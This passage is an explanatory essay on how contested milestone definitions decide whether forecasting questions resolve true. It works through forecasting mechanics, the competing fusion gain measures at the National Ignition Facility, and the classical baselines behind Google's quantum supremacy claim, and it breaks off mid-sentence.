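# How contested milestone definitions decide whether technology forecasts resolve true

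## Turning a technology milestone into a question that can be settled

A technology forecast gives the probability that a technology will reach some milestone by some date. A milestone is a named level of technical achievement, such as a fusion reaction that releases more energy than it takes in, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Forecasting tournaments score people on how accurate their probabilities are, and prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if the technology reaches the milestone. Both need somebody to decide afterwards whether the technology reached it, using a definition that the question's author wrote in advance. People often agree about what the technology did but still argue about whether it met the definition.

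In an invented example, two forecasting sites open questions about electric flight in 2027. One is titled "Will an electric aircraft cross the Atlantic before 2030?" and the other "Will a battery-powered plane fly across the Atlantic by the end of 2029?" In August 2029 a battery-powered plane flies from Newfoundland to the Azores, takes on fresh batteries and continues to Lisbon. No other electric plane attempts the crossing before the deadline. One site's rules count any journey from the North American coast to the European coast on battery power alone, so its question resolves Yes, while the other site's rules require a non-stop flight, so its question resolves No. A reader who saw only the titles would think one of the sites had made a mistake.

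The title is the *headline question*, and most readers take it to be the forecast. The *resolution criteria* are the full written conditions for settling a question as Yes, No or a date. To *resolve* a question is to settle it officially, so that a platform can score the forecasts or pay the bets. Platforms can resolve similar questions differently, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*. After Cardi B danced, and perhaps sang, in the halftime show, the prediction market Kalshi called "performance" ambiguous and paid 26 cents to Yes holders and 74 cents to No holders. Its rival Polymarket resolved a similar question Yes, a ruling that users disputed.

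### From a vague goal to a score

A forecasting question usually starts as a broad one, such as whether electric aircraft will replace jets on long routes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call this a proto-question, meaning that its general intent is clear but nobody could settle it objectively. They built a system in which AI agents search the web, propose proto-questions and then add precise criteria. It produced 14,073 questions, of which 1,499, or roughly one in nine, remained after the removal of duplicates and checks for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. Only questions with the top rating passed these checks, so the rejected ones were not necessarily bad.

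*Operationalization* means translating a vague goal into observable conditions. An Atlantic crossing is one operationalization of the goal about jets, and an airline's first scheduled electric service would be another. Each is a *proxy*, an observable test that stands in for the capability people care about, and each leaves out part of the goal.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, a winning team in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence, thinks this loss is hard to avoid. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, which nobody can score. A tournament can score whether the Chinese and Philippine navies clash, but that bears only slightly on the larger question. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions, each of which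 shifts the larger debate somewhat. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives similar advice in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which break up "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Tetlock's talk, objected that a string of separate incidents need not add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers make that conclusion more or less likely. That seems right, so a cluster gives better evidence about a vague goal but never resolves it.

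Next, the question's author writes the resolution criteria. A common check on them is the clarity test from decision analysis, which Howard (1988) named in *Decision Analysis*. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but has no judgment could resolve it without asking for clarification. Metaculus gives "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as a question that fails, because states now fight without declaring war and the clairvoyant would have to ask what "war" means. A question about "electric aircraft" also fails until its author says whether the term includes a plane with batteries and a small petrol generator.

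A question should give the deadline as an absolute date and specify what must happen by then. Metaculus tells its moderators to insist on absolute dates, since a reader ten years later may struggle to work out when "the next 100 years" began. If the deadline is 31 December, and a plane lands on 30 December but an aviation body certifies the flight in March, the answer depends on whether the deadline applies to the flight or to the certificate.

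The source a question names as evidence can also decide how it resolves. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source, and the department declined to comment for national security reasons, so Tradesports settled the contract as No. Question writers can guard against this by naming fallback sources and stating whether the question is about the source or the fact. "When will the WHO announce that the pandemic has ended?" is about the source. For a question about the hottest year on record "according to NASA", Metaculus assumes the writer wants the true answer unless the writer stresses otherwise.

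Some questions cannot be settled because the evidence they depend on is unavailable. When a human expert checked a random 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated, three needed to be annulled, or settled neither way. A US government shutdown had cut off the data for one, and the criteria for the other two named sources that did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. With only three cases, the plausible range is 1% to 8%, so the difference could be chance. The generated questions were all due to settle within about three months, whereas a milestone question can stay open for decades, which gives its sources far longer to change their methods or disappear.

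Somebody then has to rule. The *adjudicator* is the person, panel or platform that decides whether the event met the resolution criteria. When the criteria don't give a clear answer, the platform can annul the question or let the adjudicator choose the reading closest to its spirit. Gil points out that both options put forecasters off. Annulment wastes their work, and a ruling that is hard to foresee leaves them predicting the adjudicator instead of the technology. Some authors accept this from the start. Tetlock mentions a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will judge, at the end of a year, that Russia has become more aggressive. Nobody has to define "aggressive" in advance, because the panel's opinion is the outcome. (Platforms also differ in how they let users contest a ruling.)

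Last comes the score. The usual one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to Yes on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain of the wrong answer every time. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2.

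Suppose a forecaster reads only the headlines of the two electric-flight questions and gives 30% to both. The coast-to-coast question resolves Yes, for a squared error of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The non-stop question resolves No, for a squared error of (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The average is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. A second forecaster, who may hold exactly the same views about batteries, reads the criteria, sees that a stop makes the flight much easier, and gives 40% to the coast-to-coast question and 5% to the non-stop one. The second forecaster's average is about 0.18.

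Brier's aim was to stop forecasters from shading their numbers to suit the scoring system, and the algebra shows why the score works. If a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is $p$ and reports $f$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and this is smallest when $f = p$. Honesty pays. But $p$ is the chance that the adjudicator will resolve the question Yes under its criteria, and this can differ a good deal from the chance that the headline comes true in the sense a casual reader has in mind. A well-calibrated forecaster on the non-stop question should say 5% even while expecting an electric plane to get across somehow.

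Readers answer a different question from the one asked even when the wording is plain. Tetlock describes a question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views instead answered whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Metaculus has a rule that a question's title should match its resolution criteria, which helps with misleading titles but would not have helped here.

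### How a question misses what its author meant

The simplest failure is an ambiguous term. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat (animal tissue grown from cells) for under 100 dollars. According to Gil, almost every word of this proved ambiguous. One company ran a test kitchen that at first gave its food away, so it was unclear whether it "sold" anything or was a "restaurant". It was also unclear whether "regularly" had to hold at the end of 2021 or could cover any earlier period. The two brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but remained unsure it was correct.

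Criteria can also have gaps even when every word in them is clear. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech-recognition software makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article then appears in which the software makes fewer errors than people on business meetings but more in most other settings. The criteria do not cover this split result because the question writer never thought of it. Such gaps become more likely the longer a question stays open.

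A question can also resolve Yes without the intended achievement. Someone worried about states seizing a powerful technology might ask whether a government will nationalize an AI laboratory. That question could resolve Yes if the US government took over General Motors to save jobs in car manufacturing and the company happened to own a self-driving research division. When the stakes are high, people have more reason to cause such a resolution deliberately. Gil gives the example of a website's daily visits, which are a fair measure of the size of its community until someone who has bet on the number sends bots to the site.

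The opposite failure is a No resolution when the event did happen, as with the missile contract. Let $E$ be the event that the author cares about and $Y$ a Yes resolution. A good proxy keeps both $P(Y \mid E)$ and $P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E)$ close to 1. The General Motors case lowers the second probability, and the Department of Defense's silence lowered the first. A proxy can meet both conditions and still be a poor measure of technical difficulty. For example, the date when a program first outplays the best humans at the mobile game Angry Birds may depend mostly on whether any well-funded laboratory decides to try.

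Tighter wording doesn't fix all of these problems. Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose wording is clear but departs from their intent, and argues that fixing the ambiguity can make misalignment worse. Tradesports had a definite rule, but a looser one would have let the adjudicator consider the evidence and pay the traders who had been right about the missile. Who is harmed also depends on what forecasters foresee. The missile traders apparently expected a confirmation, so they lost money, but their prices had still given useful information about a launch. Had they foreseen the department's silence, they would have kept their money, and the price would have given almost no information about North Korea.

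### Where a definition is open to dispute

A milestone definition has five parts that people can contest:

- The quantity measured is the number or fact that decides the matter, such as the distance flown on battery power, together with the points where the measuring starts and stops.
- The comparison is whatever the machine has to match or beat, which for an electric plane could be a modern airliner or a propeller plane from the 1930s.
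- The conditions are the circumstances in which the achievement counts, including the weather, the load and whether the plane may land on the way.
- The proxies are the tests that stand in for the capability itself, as a single crossing stands in for practical long-distance electric flight.
- The adjudicator is the one whose reading of the other parts becomes the official result.

People can argue over any of these before or after the event, and the timing matters for the common accusation of *goalpost moving*. This means changing what counts as success after seeing the result, so that a condition somebody has met no longer counts, whether or not the new standard is better. The site with the non-stop rule did not do this, because its criteria already included the word two years before the flight. It would have been goalpost moving if the person who wrote the coast-to-coast question had added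 "non-stop" after the landing in Lisbon, or if a sceptic had said in 2027 that any crossing would be convincing and then in 2029 wanted one without a stop. Opening a new, harder question beside the old one, an option Gil lists for question writers who find a flaw too late, is not goalpost moving, because the old question keeps its criteria and its forecasters keep their scores.

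## Fusion ignition and where the energy accounting begins and ends

Laser fusion shows how much can depend on the first part of a milestone definition, the quantity measured. Physicists can measure the energy a fusion experiment releases to within a few per cent. To judge the result, they divide it by the energy that went in, which they can count at four or more places. The same experiment can release more than a hundred times the energy counted at one place and a hundredth of the energy counted at another. People have used "breakeven" and "ignition" for several of the resulting milestones.

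### When the fuel heats itself

Most fusion experiments aim to join nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron carrying 14.1 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, carrying 3.5 MeV. The neutron usually escapes, but the alpha particle is electrically charged, so it collides with the surrounding fuel and heats it. About a fifth of the fusion energy can therefore help keep the reaction going.

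At fusion temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, which loses heat quickly through X-rays and conduction. *Ignition*, in the physical sense, is the point at which alpha heating exceeds all the losses, so the temperature rises without outside heating. The conditions for reaching it are called the *Lawson criterion*, after John Lawson, the British engineer who first analysed them in 1955.

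Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the criterion from a balance of powers. In a plasma of density $n$ and temperature $T$, ignition requires

$$\frac{1}{4}n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon_\alpha \;\geq\; C_B n^2\sqrt{T} + \frac{3nT}{\tau_E}$$

The left side is the alpha heating, where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and $\varepsilon_\alpha$ is the 3.5 MeV of each alpha particle. On the right, the first term is the loss to X-rays, with $C_B$ a constant. The second is the heat that leaks out, and $\tau_E$ is the time the plasma takes to leak as much heat as it holds. Rearranging gives

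$$n\tau_E \;\geq\; \frac{3T}{\frac{1}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon_\alpha - C_B\sqrt{T}}$$

so at a given temperature the plasma needs a large enough product of density and time. Below about 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or roughly 50 million degrees, the X-ray loss is larger than the alpha heating, and no density or time is enough.

In laser fusion, the fuel also loses energy by expanding as it explodes. Physicists have published several versions of the ignition criterion that try to account for this loss, and these versions don't always give the same result.

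The main laser fusion experiment is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US government built it mainly to check simulations of nuclear weapons, which it stopped testing in 1992. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, whose inner wall gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a 2-millimetre capsule at the centre. The rest of the capsule implodes, compressing and heating the fuel inside. The fusion burn lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

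### One output and four inputs

Energy is lost at every step of this process, so the input shrinks as it gets closer to the fuel. Let $Y$ be the yield, the total fusion energy released. The four common gains are

$$G_{\text{fuel}}=\frac{Y}{E_{\text{fuel}}},\quad G_{\text{capsule}}=\frac{Y}{E_{\text{capsule}}},\quad G_{\text{target}}=\frac{Y}{E_{\text{laser}}},\quad G_{\text{grid}}=\frac{Y}{E_{\text{grid}}}$$

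All four gain formulas have the same numerator. Breakeven means a gain of one, so each formula has its own breakeven point. The figures below are for NIF's shot of 5 December 2022, which released about 3.1 megajoules (MJ).

| Gain | What counts as the input | Input | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Energy delivered to the fuel by compression | about 0.018 MJ | about 173 |
| Capsule gain | X-ray energy absorbed by the capsule | about 0.26 MJ | about 12 |
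| Target gain | Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Grid gain | Electricity used to fire the laser | about 300 MJ | about 0.01 |

*Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) reports the first three gains, and the inputs for the fuel and the capsule are the yield divided by the gain. The grid figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Breakeven Is a Science Breakthrough* and is the least certain of the four. According to Abu-Shawareb (2024), the facility typically consumes 100 times the laser energy, which would be about 205 MJ. Kritcher, NIF's lead designer, gave a figure of more than 300 to 400 MJ in a 2023 talk, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*. All of these figures give a grid gain between 0.8% and 1.5%.

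Grid gain, which Wurzel and Hsu call wall-plug gain, still counts the output as heat. A power plant has to turn that heat into electricity, and sources define the resulting *engineering gain* differently. Wurzel and Hsu divide the electricity a plant sends to the grid by the electricity it feeds back into itself. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) instead divides all the electricity the plant generates by the amount it feeds back, so its figure is always exactly one higher. A plant that generates just enough to run itself has an engineering gain of zero by the first definition and one by the second, so anyone writing a question about "engineering breakeven" needs to specify the definition.

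### Missing ignition, and finding breakeven in the fuel

In 1997, before NIF existed, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* found no consensus among laser-fusion researchers about what ignition meant, so it adopted target gain above one as its working definition.

The committee had reason to think the choice of definition would hardly matter. Livermore's simulations predicted a gain of about 6 at NIF's planned laser energy, with the yield rising from almost nothing to its full value over a small range of laser energies. The committee also marked two earlier points on this rise. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha heating doubles the temperature at the centre of the fuel, and at about 0.3 the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it. If NIF's gain had risen as abruptly as predicted, it would have passed all three points at about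 the same time. Instead, NIF's best target gain was 0.09 in February 2021, 0.72 that August and 1.5 in December 2022, so it took 22 months to cross the range where the definitions conflict.

The glossary of the National Research Council's *Interim Report* (2012) on fusion energy defines ignition in two ways. In the broad sense, ignition means that self-heating maintains the plasma without any external energy. For inertial fusion, the approach NIF uses, it means that the energy released exceeds the energy applied to the target.

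The choice of standard still made no difference when the National Ignition Campaign, the programme meant to achieve ignition at NIF, ended on 30 September 2012, because NIF had failed by either one. The size of the shortfall depended on the measure. According to the National Research Council's 2013 report, the best shots reached about half the product of pressure and time that ignition required. On Livermore's own performance index, where a score of 1 means an even chance of ignition, they reached about 0.1. These figures are consistent because the index is the cube of the first ratio, and 0.5 cubed is 0.125.

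The 2013 report also counted ignition as achieved only if NIF demonstrated it "in multiple cases", since a power plant would need to repeat it many times.

A year after the campaign ended, NIF released more fusion energy than the imploding fuel had received, and some accounts called this "scientific break-even". *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, from about October 2013, objected that the term had meant something else for 40 years. All the earlier uses it lists compare the fusion energy with the energy of the laser or the energy applied to the target. They include an article from Livermore itself and a 2007 statement by the head of the NIF project. By that standard, NIF's best gain was 0.0078, less than a hundredth of breakeven.

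The note is convincing about usage. Fuel gain above one was real progress, but calling it scientific breakeven moved the start of the energy accounting past the laser, the hohlraum and the capsule, where about 99% of the energy is lost. Not every outlet followed the new usage. Popular Science's report on this series of experiments, *National Ignition Facility Announces Record Amount Of Fusion Energy*, still described getting more energy out of fusion than scientists put in as "an elusive goal".

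### The shot of August 2021

On 8 August 2021 NIF released 1.37 MJ, eight times its previous record. The target gain was about 0.72 and the capsule gain was 5.8, the first capsule gain above one. The laboratory said the result put researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition", according to Nuclear Engineering International. A year later, *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues, 2022) described the same shot as ignition and reported that it had met nine formulations of the Lawson criterion. The paper also listed the 1997 definition, which the shot had failed.

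Sources differ on how much laser energy went in. The 2022 paper gives 1.917 MJ in its results table and rounds it to 1.92 in the abstract. Abu-Shawareb's 2024 paper lists 1.89 MJ for the same shot. It also notes that the team had to lower reported laser energies by a few per cent because neutrons had disturbed the instruments, which probably explains the difference. Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, gives 1.97 MJ, which is probably a slip because it would make the gain 0.70, while the same sentence gives 0.72.

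None of this matters for a threshold of one, because 1.37 MJ is well below every figure for the laser. But it could decide a question about "a gain of at least 70%", since dividing 1.37 by 1.97 gives 69.5%, while dividing it by 1.89 gives 72.5%. The yield is also uncertain. The 2024 paper lists it as 1.3 ± 0.07 MJ, and using 1.3 puts the gain just below 70% again.

The laboratory then tried to repeat the result. Mark Herrmann, then a deputy director at Livermore, said its managers approved three more shots, while Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of its fusion programme, recalled four. The yields ranged from less than a fifth to about half of the August figure, and the team suspected tiny flaws in the capsules. Hurricane told Cartlidge that these shots had also satisfied some forms of the Lawson criterion. However, it was doubtful whether NIF had met the 2013 requirement of success in multiple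 cases.

### Two ways to define ignition

Hurricane argued that the Lawson definition is the one that counts, and described breakeven as "the next public relations event", though an important one that the team still wanted to reach. The physical argument for the Lawson definition is good. Between March and August 2021 the laser energy barely changed, but the yield rose more than ninefold and the fuel temperature roughly doubled, as expected of a runaway process. Nothing comparable happens in the plasma when the target gain passes one. If a hohlraum leaked a little more energy and the laser made up the loss, the fuel would behave the same way but the target gain would be lower.

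Abu-Shawareb and colleagues also explain why people treated target gain and ignition as the same thing. The power balance in an implosion is hard to assess near the tipping point, and methods for doing so appeared only in the past decade. Target gain was a reasonable stand-in for ignition in 1997, when nobody could check for ignition directly.

But the methods used to test for Lawson ignition are also the definition's main weakness. Target gain is calculated from two measured energies, whereas the Lawson tests need quantities such as the pressure at the centre of the fuel, which physicists infer from other measurements using models. The tests can also give conflicting results. Two shots from February and March 2021, with target gains below 0.1, had already passed one of them. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues note that some of the tests leave out the energy lost in expansion. Such tests can't distinguish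 ignition from a *burning plasma*, an earlier stage in which alpha heating exceeds the external heating but not yet all the losses. That is a sensible reason to discount them, but it would not have helped an adjudicator whose criteria required only "a published Lawson-type criterion".

The Breakthrough Institute has a different objection, that "ignition" misleads readers by suggesting a fire that keeps burning once lit. NIF's fuel blows apart almost at once, and every shot needs the laser again. The institute prefers "breakeven" or "target gain". Wurzel and Hsu call the same measure scientific gain and favour it as a guide to the unsolved physics, because it includes every loss between the vessel wall and the fuel. In laser fusion, target gain is also a harder test than ignition. So little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel that a shot effectively has to ignite to break even, but the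 August 2021 shot ignited and still fell short of breakeven.

For a forecasting question, target gain is the better wording, because two people with the same data will nearly always resolve it the same way. But a forecaster scored only on target gain would have got no credit for predicting the August 2021 shot, which was the larger physical step. That shot yielded eight times as much energy as any before it, while the first shot to pass a gain of one yielded a little over twice as much as the August 2021 shot.

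### December 2022 and four wordings of the same question

NIF passed the 1997 threshold on 5 December 2022, using 2.05 MJ of laser light and a thicker capsule. The US energy secretary announced the result on 13 December. The widely quoted yield of 3.15 MJ is consistent with the 2024 paper's figure of 3.1 MJ, which has an uncertainty of 0.16 MJ. Kritcher said in a talk that NIF "now meets all definitions for ignition". That was true of the definitions discussed so far, except for the requirement for multiple successes.

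Suppose that in 2010 four forecasting sites had each opened a question titled "Will laser fusion achieve ignition or breakeven by 2022?", with different resolution criteria. "By 2022" could mean before the year began or before it ended, so the table shows both.

| Resolution criteria | Date the criteria are met | Deadline 31 December 2021 | Deadline 31 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy exceeds the energy delivered to the fuel | Autumn 2013 | Yes | Yes |
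| Alpha heating exceeds all losses (Lawson criterion) | 8 August 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion energy exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target | 5 December 2022 | No | Yes |
| Fusion energy exceeds the electricity drawn from the grid | Not met by late 2026 | No | No |

The first and third dates are more than nine years apart, and the fourth question would still be unresolved. A forecaster could have given 95% to the first question and 1% to the last without inconsistency.

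The answer in the second row depends on when the adjudicator ruled and which test they applied. An adjudicator ruling in January 2022 would probably have resolved the question No, because the laboratory had described NIF as at the threshold of ignition. The paper that supports a Yes came out in August 2022. An adjudicator who treated passing any one of the published tests as sufficient could have dated ignition to February 2021.

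The third question resolves Yes with 26 days to spare, but small additions to its criteria would have changed the answer to No. One is a requirement for a peer-reviewed paper by the deadline, because the journal did not publish the result until February 2024. Another is a requirement for two successes, which the National Research Council used in 2013, because the second success came in a repeat experiment in July 2023, with a target gain of 1.9.

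### Magnetic devices

The other main approach to fusion holds a thinner plasma in a magnetic field for much longer, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Here gain is the fusion power divided by the heating power that crosses the vessel wall. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, set the record in 1997 with a gain usually given as 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu list 0.64 for JET and 0.27 for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in the United States.

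The plasma in a tokamak absorbs about 90% of the heating power, while the fuel at NIF absorbs roughly 1% of the laser energy. Fuel gain and scientific gain are therefore almost equal in a tokamak, and physicists call both of them $Q$. In a tokamak, a dispute like the one in 2013 over which input energy to count would have concerned about a tenth of the energy instead of nearly all of it.

While a tokamak plasma is still warming up, part of the heating power raises its temperature instead of making up for losses. JET's method subtracts that part from the input, which makes the gain, $Q$, larger. Counting all the heating power is also legitimate, so question writers should specify which method applies.

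Comparing 0.67 with NIF's 1.5 also says little about which approach is closer to a power plant. Tokamaks turn electricity into heating power much more efficiently than lasers do. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a scientific gain of about 20 with magnetic confinement and about 100 with lasers, even if the lasers were around ten times as efficient as NIF's. By that rough measure JET had reached about 3% of the gain it would need and the December 2022 shot 1.5%. (The remaining steps need not be equally hard.)

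A scientific gain of one isn't even strictly necessary for making electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give the engineering gain of a plant as

$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_E\,(Q_{\text{sci}}+1)-1$$

where $\eta_E$ is the efficiency of turning electricity into heating and $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ the efficiency of turning the plasma's output back into electricity. If these were 0.9 and 0.95, a scientific gain of only 0.5 would give an engineering gain of about 0.3, so the plant would have power to sell. It could do this because it would recover most of the heating energy and use it again. A steam turbine converts only about 40%, so this is far from any ordinary design. They reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for a grid gain of one.

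### Where the gains stood in 2026

NIF set its fusion energy record on 7 April 2025, when it released 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) gives the laser energy as 2.08 MJ and the target gain as 4.13. NIF's director gives 2.05 MJ and 4.2 in Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026), so the denominator of the target gain differs slightly between sources. In March 2026 the laboratory still listed 8.6 MJ as the record, and one of its senior managers told NIF's users that they were "firmly in the age of ignition". Each shot uses about 300 MJ of electricity, so the record corresponds to a grid gain of about 0.03.

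NIF could not easily have beaten the record in early 2026. Brunton reported that damage to the optics had led the facility to limit the laser to 1.9 MJ. In April the government approved an upgrade, according to NNSA (2026), the nuclear weapons agency that oversees the laboratory. Brunton expects that, with enough funding, the upgraded laser will deliver 2.6 MJ from 2032 and produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy. The target gain would then be above 11, but the grid gain would be only about 0.1, even if the facility used no more electricity than it does now.

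Private companies announced several milestones in the second half of 2026, but none was breakeven on any of the four definitions. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Fuse, a Californian company, claimed a record for fusion companies of 1.27 trillion neutrons in a single shot. Even if every neutron came from a deuterium–tritium reaction, that is less than 4 joules of fusion energy. NIF's December 2022 shot produced almost 900,000 times as many neutrons. In October the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" in heating a plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the 4.3 keV minimum for igniting a deuterium–tritium plasma.

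Pacific Fusion, which plans to compress its fuel with pulses of electric current, is at an earlier stage. It announced in July that a prototype of its pulsed-power system had reached a milestone, according to POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026). NNSA reported in August that the company had broken ground on its research campus in New Mexico. These announcements could be correct and matter to the company's own design, but they would not have resolved a forecasting question about fusion breakeven.

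## Quantum supremacy and the classical computer it is compared with

A quantum computer achieves *quantum supremacy* when it does something that ordinary computers, which physicists call classical, cannot do. The *classical baseline* is the classical computer and algorithm it is compared with, and programmers can keep improving it for years after the quantum experiment. In laser fusion, physicists disagreed about which energy input to count, but each input was fixed on the day of the shot. In October 2019 Google announced that its quantum chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. By 2024 researchers had done the same calculation on graphics processors in 86 seconds.

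### What Preskill's definition left open

A classical bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two. Describing the full state of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers, called amplitudes, so each extra qubit doubles how many are needed. For 53 qubits, that is about nine quadrillion numbers.

The term "quantum supremacy" comes from the Caltech physicist John Preskill, who in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (2012) looked forward to an era when people would perform tasks with quantum systems "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers". A forecasting question would need a more specific definition.

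Preskill left the choice of task open, and the task did not have to be useful. Factoring large numbers was one candidate, but simulating exotic materials or sending single photons through a network of mirrors and beam splitters might work sooner.

The definition also doesn't specify a classical algorithm. Preskill pointed out that nobody had proved that factoring is hard for classical computers, or that they cannot simulate quantum systems efficiently in general. So in practice, "what can be achieved" means what people currently know how to do.

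It gives no time limit either, although it needs one. Thomas Wong of Creighton University points out in Nautilus' *Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment* that classical and quantum computers can solve the same problems if they have enough time.

Finally, the definition leaves open whether anyone must be able to check the output. Factoring results are easy to check because anyone can multiply the factors together. Preskill expected that the results of a quantum simulation might be hard to check with a classical computer, in which case a second quantum computer could check them.

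Later authors filled these gaps differently. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (Boixo, Isakov and colleagues, 2016) required a task beyond "state-of-the-art classical computers". *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017) required one beyond any classical computer. A review, *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), required only a solution significantly faster than the best-known classical algorithm. A thousandfold speedup would satisfy the review's definition but fail the 2017 one if a supercomputer could finish the task at all.

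Most researchers now say *quantum advantage* instead of *quantum supremacy*. In *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, LaRose (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms, but notes that some authors use "advantage" only for useful computations and that neither term has a standard definition.

### Random circuit sampling and its score

Google chose a task that suits quantum computers and has almost no practical use. It works as follows.

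1. The experimenters draw up a random circuit, which is a sequence of operations, or gates, on the qubits. Each cycle applies a randomly chosen gate to every qubit and then links neighbouring qubits in pairs. The hardest circuits on Google's chip, Sycamore, had 53 qubits and 20 cycles.
2. The chip sets every qubit to 0, runs the circuit and measures the qubits, which gives a string of 53 zeros and ones.
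3. The chip repeats this at least a million times with the same circuit. Some strings should come up more often than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit.
4. The experimenters score the strings to see how well they fit that pattern.

The score is the *linear cross-entropy benchmark*, or XEB. Let $p(z)$ be the probability that a perfect machine running the circuit would output the string $z$. If the chip produced the strings $z_1$ to $z_N$, the score is

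$$F_{\text{XEB}} = 2^n \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(z_i) \; - \; 1$$

A broken chip that outputs strings at random would pick likely and unlikely ones equally often, so the average of $p(z_i)$ would be $1/2^n$ and the score would be 0. A perfect chip picks each string in proportion to its probability, which favours the likely ones. In a random circuit the probabilities follow an exponential distribution, which makes the perfect chip's average $2/2^n$ and its score 1.

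Google put Sycamore's score on the hardest circuits at 0.002. In *Quantum supremacy*, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who reviewed Google's paper for *Nature*, describes this as roughly 99.8% random noise and 0.2% the right distribution. Detecting so weak a signal takes many more than 250,000 samples ($1/0.002^2$), but the chip can produce them in minutes.

$p(z_i)$ has to be calculated on a classical computer, but the hardest circuits are meant to be too difficult for one. Google therefore estimated the 0.002 from smaller circuits and from simplified ones with some gates removed. This was Aaronson's biggest complaint as a reviewer. In response, Google added a paragraph about a smaller speedup that it had checked directly. It also posted the chip's outputs online, and a different team later used better classical methods to calculate the score. The result matched Google's prediction,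 which confirmed that the chip had worked, but the better methods also undermined Google's claim about how hard the task was for classical computers.

XEB is a proxy for sampling correctly, and people have found shortcuts to a positive score. LaRose describes one that cuts the circuit in half and simulates one half on a single graphics processor. It takes about a second and scores 0.00027, roughly an eighth of Sycamore's score. A question that resolved Yes on any score above zero would therefore have been almost worthless.

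### Ten thousand years or two and a half days

Google's *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* gave the two times, 200 seconds and 10,000 years. IBM, which had a 53-qubit processor of its own, replied that an ideal simulation on the Summit supercomputer would take 2.5 days. The two implied speedups are

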